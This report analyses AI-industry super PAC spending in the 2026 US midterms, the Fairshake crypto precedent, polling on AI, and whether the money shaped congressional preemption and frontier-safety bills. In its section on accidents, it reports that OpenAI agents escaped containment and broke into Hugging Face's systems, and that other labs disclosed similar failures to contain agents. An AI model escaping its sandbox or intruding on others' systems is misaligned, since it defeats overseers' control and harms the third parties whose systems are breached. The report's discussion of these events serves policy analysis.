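Recent work on presidential primaries supports this. Bird and Peress (2025), in *Online Appendix to Estimating the Persuasive Effects of Advertising*, measure advertising in rating points, where 1,000 points means that the average viewer sees the ads ten times. They estimate that in the 2000 Democratic primary, 1,000 rating points of positive ads raised a candidate's vote share by about 1.5 percentage points, and the same amount of attack ads raised it by about 2.5. They found the same advantage for attack ads across the presidential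 primaries from 2000 to 2016.

#### A rough estimate for AI money

These findings allow a rough estimate of what the networks could buy, though the prices below are assumptions.

- **A House general election.** Leading the Future spent about $500,000 on its average candidate. At $1,000 per airing, that buys 500 airings and adds about 0.4 points to the candidate's share.
- **A Senate general election.** Past ads cost about $200 for each vote gained. A $5 million advantage would then bring 25,000 votes, or 1.25 points in a state with two million voters. Ads cost more now, so the true figure is probably lower.
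- **A House primary in a big city.** If a group spends $3 million on attack ads and each rating point costs $1,500, the average viewer sees the ads 20 times. At the presidential primary rate, the target loses about 5 points. In a primary with 100,000 voters, that is 5,000 votes.

The estimate for the primary is the least certain. House candidates are less well known than presidential ones, which should make ads more effective, but many viewers of a city's television stations live outside the district. Even if the true effect is half the estimate, it could decide a close race. All three estimates assume that the other side doesn't respond with more ads.

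In New York's 12th district, Alex Bores's allies did respond. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him. If attack ads are about 1.7 times as effective as positive ones, as the 2000 figures imply, his allies needed roughly $14 million to offset that, and they spent $18 million to $19 million. By this estimate, the two sides' ads roughly canceled out, perhaps with a small gain for Bores, although his allies spent much of their money late and some of it on things other than positive television ads.

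Money also goes further in a small primary because there are fewer voters to reach. Spending $500,000 comes to $10 per voter in a primary with 50,000 voters, but less than $2 in a general election with 300,000.

### The Fairshake precedent

Leading the Future shares a strategy, a leader and a major funder with the crypto super PAC Fairshake. Sledge describes the strategy as building a huge reserve, punishing candidates who favor unwelcome rules, and supporting allies and potential allies in both parties. AI donors and people who fear their influence both look to Fairshake's record. Its two most famous targets lost in 2024, and Congress passed a crypto law the following year.

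Fairshake first targeted Katie Porter, a Democratic House member running for the Senate in California. It spent about $10 million against her, and she finished third in a primary that sent the top two candidates to the general election. She trailed second place by about 16 points, a far larger margin than ads of that kind usually produce. Adam Schiff, the Democratic front-runner, had also run ads that raised the profile of the Republican Steve Garvey, who finished second.

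Fairshake's spending may well have caused the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a longtime critic of crypto. A super PAC in its network spent more than $40 million against him, according to Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). At $200 a vote, $40 million would gain 200,000 votes, and Brown lost by about 206,000. Since each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, the money could have decided the race even at a considerably higher price per vote. But Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that day, which is also enough to explain Brown's loss.

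Brown's defeat mattered less to crypto legislation than it seemed to. He chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which handled crypto bills, but he would have lost the chair even if he had won his race, because Republicans won the Senate with 53 seats.

#### Did the money produce the stablecoin law?

In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar. The Senate had passed it 68–30, with 18 Democrats in favor.

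The law had several other likely causes. Trump had campaigned as a friend of the industry, and his party controlled both chambers. A House committee had already approved a stablecoin bill in July 2023, before Fairshake's big campaigns. A Republican government would therefore probably have passed some law on the subject even if Fairshake had spent nothing.

The money could more plausibly have influenced the Democrats. Republicans could not reach 60 votes alone, and every Democrat who hesitated had seen what happened to Brown. Fairshake had also spent about $10 million each on two new Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, and both voted for the bill. Yet Gallego had helped block it in May until its sponsors agreed to changes. If the spending influenced him, it made him willing to support a crypto law, but not whatever text the industry's allies offered.

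The industry's next bill was harder to pass. The CLARITY Act, which would set how regulators oversee digital tokens, was still before the Senate in September 2026. Democrats wanted stronger ethics rules because Trump had made $1.2 billion from his crypto businesses in a year, according to PBS's *A whiplash election year enters its final stretch*. Fairshake had plenty of money that year too, but its cause had become tied to a dispute voters could easily understand. Brown ran again in 2026, and this time the crypto industry spent millions on the losing side.

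#### How AI differs

Few voters cared about stablecoins. In a Politico poll, more than half of Americans said they had never bought cryptocurrency and never would, and only 3 percent had heard of Fairshake. A senator could therefore please the industry without upsetting many voters. AI is riskier for politicians because people encounter it at work, in schools and in arguments over data centers.

Fairshake also had no rival of comparable size, while AI companies and their staff have funded both sides. An analyst told Good Morning America (2026) that "the big companies are not united". Public First can therefore offer some protection to a legislator whom Leading the Future threatens. Nobody could offer Brown protection on a similar scale. But the two sides are not equally rich. In the spring, Innovation Council Action, the group that planned to score lawmakers on Trump's AI agenda, announced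 that it would spend at least $100 million.

In one respect, AI companies that oppose safety rules have an easier task than the crypto industry had. Crypto companies needed Congress to pass a law, whereas a bill on audits or loss of control fails if Congress does nothing. The AI companies lose this advantage when they seek preemption, which requires Congress to act.

### What voters say about AI

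The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. Majorities of Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said it was too fast. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

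Answers to this kind of question depend heavily on the wording and the answer choices. The table compares the poll with results from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026), Fox News, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), and Politico.

| Poll | When in 2026 | Who answered | Said "too fast" or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
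| Fox News | January | Registered voters | About 60% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | Adults | 63% |
| Politico | April | Adults | 44% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | Adults | 71% |
| Gold | September | Voters | About 50% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Adults | 64% |

Opinion probably didn't jump by 27 points between April and May. Pew's February poll recorded 16 percent of people as "not sure". Without them, its figure would be 75 percent, higher than AP-NORC's in September. The polls show that far more people think AI is moving too fast than too slowly, but they don't show that worry grew during the campaign.

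In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults also said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, the main theme of Build American AI's advertising. Another survey in October found that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

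Almost nobody wants AI to escape human control, so it is easy to express support for keeping it. The question included no costs and no particular rule, so a person who answered yes might support the FRONTIER Act's audits, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's government tests, or neither. The same is true of a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, 8 percent of voters in closely divided House districts wanted no regulation and 81 percent supported "guardrails," which even Leading the Future says it supports.

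Voters have no clear view on preemption either. When Fox News asked in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress.

### Would voters punish a candidate for taking AI money?

Polls that ask directly suggest that they would. Politico's survey offered people pairs of imaginary candidates, and they were much less likely to choose one whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules. (The firm that ran the survey is called Public First but has no connection with the super PAC network.)

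Guardrails Action, an advocacy group allied with the super PAC Guardrails Alliance, got an even stronger result in a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three quarters said that learning a candidate had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to support that candidate (Landymore, 2026, *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*). A quarter said they would switch parties to vote for someone who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centers.

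The question described a donation that super PACs can't legally make. "Accepted a donation" also sounds worse than what usually happens, which is that a group buys ads without asking the candidate. The claim about switching parties is hard to believe, because if a quarter of one party's voters switched in an evenly divided state, the margin would change by 25 points.

Respondents in both polls also knew that AI money was involved, which most real voters never learn. Only 9 percent of Americans in Politico's survey had heard of Leading the Future, while 48 percent had heard of the National Rifle Association. Most of the network's candidate ads didn't mention AI, so the primary voters who chose its candidates may have disliked AI money as much as the polls suggest but not known that any was involved. An opponent can tell them, as Annie Andrews did in South Carolina with "Data Center Darline",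 but that takes money and airtime that the opponent could use for other attacks.

Voters who do know may still care more about other issues. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) found that in July 2026 voters most wanted congressional candidates to talk about the economy, and many specifically mentioned prices. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that Americans were willing to vote against candidates over AI, but people who have just answered a series of questions about AI will naturally say that it matters. When they vote, they also have to consider inflation, immigration and which party they want in power.

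AI also gives voters little reason to choose one party over the other. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. A worried voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI will decide on other grounds. This could change if one party took up the issue, and 67 percent of adults already disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

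Voting for an AI safety bill is therefore unlikely to win or lose a member of Congress much public support. The main electoral danger is that a well-funded group that dislikes the vote will attack the member over an issue voters care about more, as Think Big did with its ads about Bores and ICE.

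## What the record in Congress shows about the money's influence

Leading the Future's main legislative goal was a federal law that would override state AI laws. Congress rejected one such proposal before the network existed and dropped another after the network started advertising. Congress also passed none of the bills on loss of control and testing, which many of the network's critics thought it was spending money to block.

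| Date | In Washington | Leading the Future at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senate votes 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill | Did not exist |
| November–December 2025 | House Republican leaders try to put preemption in the annual defense bill, then drop it | $10 million issue campaign under way; first candidate ads in December |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | $50.8 million raised by the end of the month |
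| 20 March 2026 | White House sends Congress its recommendations for a national framework | $11.3 million spent on races by early March |
| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan release the Great American AI Act as a draft | $4.2 million spent against Alex Bores |
| 23 July 2026 | Six House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Bores had lost a month earlier; the lead committee held $31.5 million at the end of June |
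| 19 November 2026 | Trahan summarizes a revised FRONTIER Act; three other House members outline their own bill | Just over $20 million left |

### Preemption before and after the money

Neither network can have influenced the Senate's vote in July 2025, so the vote gives some idea of how preemption fared without their money. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, because senators often join the winning side once a provision is sure to fail. By November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language that would stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

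This time, Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, was running ads for a uniform national policy and planning thousands of calls to lawmakers' offices. Republican leaders still left preemption out of the defense bill.

A defender of the campaign could fairly say that it had been running for only a few weeks and that its task was harder, because the budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, while most legislation needs 60 votes. LawAI calculated in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to pass preemption the ordinary way, and thought the most likely outcome was that nothing would pass.

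Republicans also disagreed about preemption, which Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, called the party's biggest internal divide on technology. Republican states were writing their own rules for tech platforms, many of their representatives in Congress were reluctant to override those rules, and governors were defending them against the White House. A member from one of these states had a good reason to oppose preemption that was unrelated to Public First, which was just forming at the time.

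With his executive order, Trump tried to get part of the same result without Congress. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order did not stop the states, which were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Congress also did not enact the framework that the White House proposed in March.

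The terms offered to the states' defenders did change. The 2025 ban would have given them nothing in return, but by June 2026 three House Democrats (Trahan, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters) were sponsoring a draft that combined preemption with audits and incident reports. Leading the Future could count that as progress, since Democrats had not previously put their names to a proposal like it.

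Republicans' need for seven Democratic votes in the Senate explains the change at least as well as the money does. To win those votes, Republicans have to offer something Democrats want, and federal safety rules are an obvious choice. If fear of attack ads had made the Democrats accept preemption, they would have had little leverage to demand audits in exchange.

### Who supported and opposed the bills

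Leading the Future's position on the three main bills is unclear. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto called for "strong and smart" national rules in May and used nearly the same words after the Manhattan primary in June, without naming a bill either time. That phrase could describe the FRONTIER Act or something much weaker. The network presumably disliked S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would let the Energy Department demand a company's model weights. Its preference between the June draft and the July bill is less obvious, because the July bill had stricter audits but also preemption with no end date.

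OpenAI's position is clearer, though the company is not among the network's disclosed donors. On 2 June it published a proposal for a federal framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI wanted Congress to write the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws into federal law, then preempt the states, and to strengthen CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, released two days later, would have done all of this, and Trahan's office described the state laws as "federalized".

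This is the closest match between a bill's text and the wishes of a company connected to the network. But Obernolte had been working on the draft for months, so OpenAI may have tailored its proposal to a bill it knew was coming. The company could also have influenced the draft without a super PAC. Sam Altman, its chief executive, met congressional leaders that week. A photograph published with Saxena's article shows its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, on a panel in September with Obernolte and Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat.

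On the other side, Brad Carson helps lead Public First, but he criticized the draft as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. He said it would turn the states' current minimum standards into a "federal ceiling". Earlier that week, Roll Call reported, his group had begun running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, that called on her to reject any ban on state AI laws. The draft was the House's most detailed safety proposal, and Trahan was one of its two main authors. She was therefore under pressure from advertising before she released it, but the ads came from people who wanted more regulation.

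Other safety groups also liked the draft's rules but objected to how much state law it would preempt. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". LawAI concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

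The FRONTIER Act moved in both of those directions. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates for the improvement. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now agreed that the sponsors had "incorporated extensive feedback", according to Capitol Releases. Outside groups therefore seem to have changed the bill by commenting on it. They didn't get everything they wanted, since the sponsors also removed the three-year limit on preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the July bill an improvement but still wanted critical changes, objecting to the preemption clause and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

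Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed the June draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Besides frontier safety laws, the draft would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images, according to a list from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). A consumer group could oppose the draft to save those laws without objecting to its rules on loss of control.

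The sponsors had put audits and incident reports in the same bill as preemption. This was a serious problem for the safety provisions because the people most likely to support them were also the most likely to object to preemption. Dropping preemption would have pleased Carson, but the bill would probably have lost its Republican sponsors, who presented the bill as an alternative to a patchwork of state rules.

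### Which sponsors got help

| Member | Proposal | On the 2026 ballot? | What AI groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (R) | FRONTIER Act | Yes | Leading the Future reportedly spent about $259,000 for him; AnthroPAC gave $3,500 |
| Suhas Subramanyam (D) | FRONTIER Act | Yes | Leading the Future reportedly endorsed him |
| Lori Trahan (D) | FRONTIER Act | Yes | Carson's advocacy group ran issue ads against preemption in her state |
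| Celeste Maloy (R) | November outline | Yes | Public First spent more than $950,000 on her primary |
| Josh Hawley (R) | S. 2938 | No | Public First Action featured him in ads aimed at conservatives |
| Richard Blumenthal (D) | S. 2938 | No | AnthroPAC gave $3,500 |

Leading the Future helped two supporters of rules for frontier models. Both sponsored a bill under which developers could pay up to $1 million a day for hiding a loss of control. This help fits the network's claim that it would accept federal safeguards as long as they replaced state ones.

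Obernolte's job could also explain the network's help. He chairs the House Research and Technology Subcommittee, so AI investors would have wanted his goodwill whatever bill he was writing. The network spent about half as much on him as on its average candidate, which doesn't look like a special reward for the bill.

The record also gives little support to the suspicion that the money bought a softer bill. Most of the changes between June and July made the rules stricter. A developer might welcome permanent preemption and the loss of the whistleblower protections, but nothing connects those changes to the network's spending. Because so many changes went the other way, showing that the money bought these two would require much stronger evidence than a contribution and a clause that favors the donor.

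Perhaps the most informative fact is that the network spent money against only one candidate, Bores. It did not attack any of the six FRONTIER Act sponsors, or Maloy, or Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, who wanted the government to be able to shut models down. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote the bill that the industry had most reason to dislike, but neither faces election in 2026, because their terms run to 2031 and 2029. The lack of spending against them is therefore no evidence that the network would leave alone a senator with the same views in a hard race.

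Bores had written a state law, while the sponsors of a federal bill that would replace such laws got help or were left alone. If the money influenced members of Congress at all, this pattern may have encouraged them to include preemption in safety bills rather than deterred them from writing such bills. This is speculative, and the need for votes from both parties would have pushed them toward the same compromise anyway.

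### Did the money scare legislators off?

Many observers expected the money to influence Congress. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, wrote that the industry wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, wrote that one could as easily imagine "a Congress paralysed by fear" of the spending as a coming backlash against AI. He thought the situation was unclear and either reading was possible, and he expected the money's effects to show only after the midterms.

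The idea that Congress was paralyzed on AI got some support in June, when Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told NPR that "little energy" was going into writing federal standards before the elections. But the same story, carried by Michigan Public, said that momentum in Congress had stalled on nearly everything else as well, which fear of an AI super PAC can't explain.

The weeks after Bores's defeat are a better test of the money's influence. All six sponsors of the June draft came back a month later with stricter rules. If the result had badly frightened legislators, some of the six would probably have dropped out or weakened the bill. Lieu and Moran unveiled their "kill switch" bill at almost the same time, a Republican senator was promoting another one in September, and three House members published their outline after the election.

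This is good evidence against a general panic, but it doesn't rule out that the money deterred some members. The six had already committed themselves in public, and their bill offered the industry preemption. A more nervous colleague who dropped a bill before mentioning it to anyone would not appear in the record. Suppose 12 members would otherwise have sponsored safety bills, but fear of attack ads stopped five of them and a frightening accident persuaded eight others. There would then be 15 sponsors, and an observer would see growing interest and conclude that fear had stopped nobody.

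#### What members and insiders said

Members gave other reasons for the delay. Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves, and Senate majority leader John Thune doubted that his own bill would get "any traction". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, cited the calendar, saying an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and likely impossible in the session after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

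Election money appears in none of these explanations, but few politicians would admit to fearing a super PAC, so their silence is weak evidence that the money had no influence. Confidential interviews with members' staff would be more useful. The closest thing so far is the anonymous prediction, from the other side, that Leading the Future would not repeat its campaign against Bores.

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but his remark doesn't settle whether the money affected AI safety bills. He presumably knew more than most people about the network's results, since OpenAI's president was one of its largest donors. He also had a reason to disparage it, because OpenAI had been trying to distance itself from the network since at least June, when he said he had no plans to give money in the midterms, according to Latent Space's *Sam Altman distances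 OpenAI from PAC, says no plans for midterm donations* (2026). Campaign money can also make people already in office more careful even when it fails to elect anyone.

Bot Mutiny quoted Bores telling The Intercept that the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He too had an interest in saying so, since the alternative was that the industry had gained something by beating him. His claim is still plausible, because the Manhattan race got national coverage that a politician seeking attention for AI safety might have found hard to buy.

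#### Pressure from other directions

Republicans in Congress also had to worry about President Trump, who was more powerful than Leading the Future. The network had annoyed the White House by October 2025, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, later backed a separate group with its own scorecard for lawmakers. A Republican member could therefore displease the network without displeasing the president, or the reverse.

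On safety rules, though, Trump and the network pushed in the same direction. Trump opposed regulation, and his White House had pressed Doug Fiefia to drop his transparency bill in Utah. The president can threaten a Republican with a primary challenge in a social media post. If some Republicans in Congress avoided safety bills, fear of Trump is a simpler explanation than fear of a network his own staff disliked, but members' behavior can't show which one motivated them.

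Democrats faced some pressure to keep their distance from the network. A campaign called Bleeding the Future brought together more than 50 groups, including Indivisible and the Sunrise Movement, to get politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future. It attributes the super PAC to ChatGPT and Palantir, although neither OpenAI nor Palantir appears among the disclosed donors. Candidates can't legally control independent spending, so the pledge can at most get them to denounce the network's help. But if the network's support becomes embarrassing in a Democratic primary, the network has less to offer Democrats who vote its way and must rely more on threats.

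The evidence that the money deters members of Congress consists mostly of people's reasons for expecting it to. There is no public case of a member abandoning a bill on loss of control or testing because of either network.

### Other reasons Congress did what it did

#### Accidents and new models

Events at AI companies are much easier to link to particular proposals than campaign money is. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Lieu and Moran's "kill switch" bill followed, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

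By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents. LawAI and the think tank CSIS held an event on the subject, and Subramanyam gave the keynote speech (LawAI, 2026). The same month he asked for containment language in the FRONTIER Act, citing the Hugging Face breach. In this case an accident led within weeks to a request to change a specific bill, and the congressman explained the connection himself. Nobody has documented a similar sequence that starts with election spending.

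Anthropic's Mythos model drew Washington's attention in April, before the June draft and the Manhattan primary. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced S. 2938 seven months earlier, so the model doesn't explain why they introduced it.

These events explain why members wrote bills, but not why Congress failed to pass them. If anything, they make the failure more puzzling.

#### Action by the president

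About two days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft came out, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A voluntary program can weaken the case for a law, because hesitant members can say the government is already testing the models and Congress should wait for the results. It can also strengthen the case by showing that even an administration hostile to regulation thinks the models need testing.

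Supporters of legislation soon gained another argument when, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models came back on 1 July. LawAI called this the Fable incident and said it clearly showed that the country needed a transparent and legally sound way to handle such risks. The sponsors' summary of the June draft of the FRONTIER Act had not mentioned an emergency procedure, but one appeared the following month. The incident and the procedure were at least as close in time as Bores's defeat and the bill's introduction.

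The voluntary accord that companies signed with Trump on 29 September came too late to explain the inaction earlier that month, but it could affect what happens next. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Opponents of the FRONTIER Act can now argue that companies are already doing what it would require. Its supporters can reply that a company can abandon a voluntary promise, and that one which already employs an auditor has little to lose from a law requiring audits.

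Trump's opposition was a more direct obstacle. Roll Call cited it in September as part of the reason consensus was hard to reach. Republicans controlled both chambers, and party leaders are usually reluctant to spend time on a bill their own president may veto.

#### Time and procedure

The FRONTIER Act had less than two months, including the August recess, between its introduction and the last weeks before the campaign. The House would rarely pass a bill that fast if it created a new under secretary and went to two committees. S. 2938 had much longer, but it went to committee in September 2025, before Leading the Future had bought any ads about candidates, and most bills never leave committee anyway.

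Kennedy's own proposal shows how limited the options were. He planned to ask for unanimous consent on 16 September for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a roll call, but a single senator can block it by objecting, and Kennedy didn't know whether anyone would. He chose this method because he thought his was the only doable idea in the near term.

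Lack of time is not a complete explanation, because the House did take up one AI-related bill. The Associated Press reported that on the same day, the House passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only action Congress could plausibly take before the elections.

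Voters complain to their representatives about electricity bills, but very few people write in about third-party assessments of internal AI use. The power bill was also easy for the industry to accept, and Build American AI had already praised Texas for making companies pay for their power infrastructure. The vote therefore shows that Congress could act on an AI issue voters cared about, but not that it would have defied Leading the Future to do so.

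The need for 60 Senate votes, the split among Republicans, the president's opposition and the short calendar would have made a federal safety law unlikely in 2026 even if nobody had formed an AI super PAC. Election money may have made passage harder still, but with so many other obstacles, a bill's failure is very weak evidence that it did.

### The next Congress

Democratic majorities in both chambers will change who decides what gets a hearing and a vote. Democratic committee chairs will be able to investigate AI companies without the president's approval. This could matter for loss-of-control incidents because much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies' own disclosures. A committee could call the engineers involved in an AI system's escape to testify even if the FRONTIER Act never passes.

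Passing laws will be harder than holding hearings. Biometric Update wrote before the election that control of both chambers would create more room for legislation, but that industry opposition and divisions among Democrats could narrow any resulting laws. Democrats split in June, when three House Democrats sponsored a preemption clause that others in their party rejected the same day.

Democrats may not put frontier models first either. Biometric Update wrote that they might pursue a federal baseline covering areas such as data collection, civil rights testing, consent for biometric data, and limits on data brokers. Most of these have wider support among the party's usual allies than rules on whether a model can evade its developer's controls. A bill on loss of control might have to compete with them for committee time, or join them in a large package that gives every interest group something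 to oppose.

From January, Senate Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60, just as Republicans have needed Democratic votes until now. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. A safety bill will therefore probably need Trump's signature, and his administration has asked for a national framework that overrides burdensome state laws.

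Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as a unique opportunity. He thinks members who want "heavy-handed" regulation will have to accept a lighter version that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Someone with the opposite politics could use the same facts to argue that Trump will have to accept real safeguards if he wants preemption, because Democratic leaders now control whether it gets a vote. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith don't expect the midterms to end the patchwork of state laws, but they think a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

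Delay is also worse for Leading the Future than it was when the network launched. At that time no state had enacted a frontier safety law, so developers faced almost no such rules if Congress did nothing. California and Illinois have since enacted theirs, and New York's takes effect on 1 January. If the new Congress does nothing, those laws will stay in force and other states can copy them. The companies behind the network may therefore be more willing than they were in 2025 to accept federal audits in exchange for preemption. Public First's allies may demand more in return, because a stalemate is now easier for them to accept.
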